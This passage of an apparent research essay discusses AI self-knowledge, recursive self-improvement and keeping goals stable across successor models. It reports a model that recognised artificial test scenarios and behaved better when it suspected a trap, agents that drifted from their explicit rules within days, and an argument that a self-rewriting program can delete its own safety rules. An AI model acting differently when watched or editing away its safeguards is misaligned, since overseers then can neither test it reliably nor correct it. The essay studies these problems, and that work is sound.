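| Self-modelling | Knowing one's own abilities and limits | Partial |
| Self-simulation | Predicting one's own behaviour | Weak |
| Self-evaluation | Finding one's own errors | Unreliable |
| Self-modification | Using this knowledge to change | Shallow, with gains that stop after a few rounds |

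The experiments on self-knowledge mostly support these ratings. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suggest three causes: a model cannot read its own weights, which are far larger than the longest text it can take in; it does limited computation for each word, though reasoning in writing partly makes up for this; and its remarks about itself may only repeat phrases from its training.

They also cite evidence that self-improvement stalls when a model can rely only on its own judgement. In *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025), for example, three small models from 2024 revised their own answers ten times. The amount of text they changed in each round fell by 55% between the first rounds and rounds six and seven, while their accuracy in arithmetic and coding stayed the same or fell slightly. After one outside check, such as a verified calculation, the next revisions were 28% larger. Larger revisions are not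 necessarily better, and these models are old, but the pattern matches other reports.

This evidence is better explained by a lack of outside checks than by a lack of self-knowledge. The check that restarted the revisions gave the models a fact about the world but did not change their self-knowledge. Owen and Bye's agents also went wrong where no outside check forced them to discount lucky runs. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang accept that a related problem, the decay of models trained on their own output, would affect even a system with perfect self-knowledge. Human scientists have also kept improving their methods for centuries by testing them against results, even though people often invent explanations of their own behaviour, as psychologists have known since the 1970s.

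A good self-model would still be useful. An AI that could predict the effect of a change to its training would save expensive experiments, which might greatly speed up growth. The evidence suggests that self-knowledge is one of several aids to improvement, and gives little support to the idea that a system needs a certain level of it before it can improve.

### Growth with little theory

In a comment under *We are confused about agency*, Wyeth suspects that people can build, with very little theory, an agent that recursively improves itself. He doubts that such growth depends on a solved theory of reflection, which is a long way off, and gives the current course of machine learning as the example. He finds this unsatisfying. Theorists have good concepts for self-improving agents, including the recursion theorem and logical induction, but the systems they design with them tend to be less practical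 than cruder ones from machine learning.

The record so far supports Wyeth. Programmers got working self-modifying agents by dropping the demand for proof, and the laboratories have trained successive generations of models without a theorem about trust between them. None of this has yet produced an AI that does research unaided, so a theoretical obstacle could still turn up. But Kirgis et al. and Owen and Bye recorded failures such as weak experiments and searching for lucky results, none of which suggests such an obstacle.

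### Keeping the same goals

Those who put reflection first can reply that building a more capable successor is easier than building one that keeps its predecessor's goals, and that a theory of reflection may be needed only to preserve the goals. A developer can measure a successor's skill by giving it problems with known answers. Nobody has a comparable test for goals, because a system that recognises a test can behave differently during it. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* describes how Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often realised that a scenario was artificial and then acted according to what it thought the scenario was for. It tended to behave well if it suspected a trap and worse if it took the scenario for a puzzle or a game. Good behaviour in such a test is therefore weak evidence of what the model would do when the stakes are real.

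On this view, someone has to judge the successor by how it reasons, which is the problem that tiling theory addresses. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that a program able to rewrite all of its code can rewrite any safety rule written there, as well as the part that enforces the rule. They conclude that a guarantee has to come from hardware or people the program cannot alter. Their proof shows only that some sequence of edits would remove the rule. A program that values the rule and judges its edits well might never make those edits. But relying on this requires knowing that its judgement survives every edit, which is again a question of trust in successors.

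Given this reply, the theory explains whether people would like the outcome of growth rather than whether growth will happen, and that was MIRI's original reason for working on it. The theory could still affect the speed of growth if an AI had goals of its own. Such an AI might hesitate, as people might, to build a successor it couldn't trust, so growth would be slower while the theory remained unsolved. But competition between companies discourages such caution, and an AI that didn't consider the problem wouldn't hesitate.

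Part of the problem of making goals last does not involve successors. The agents in the Kirgis study had explicit rules about paper length, exploration time and the use of outside reviews, and they drifted from those rules within six days without any change to their code. Better training might fix that without any theory of reflection. Wyeth's critic, by contrast, believes that a mind can make some decisions about itself permanent. The critic expects never to choose to torture someone pointlessly, however much they might otherwise change themselves. Many people would say the same. Nobody can yet explain which property of a mind makes such a decision last, or check whether an AI has that property.
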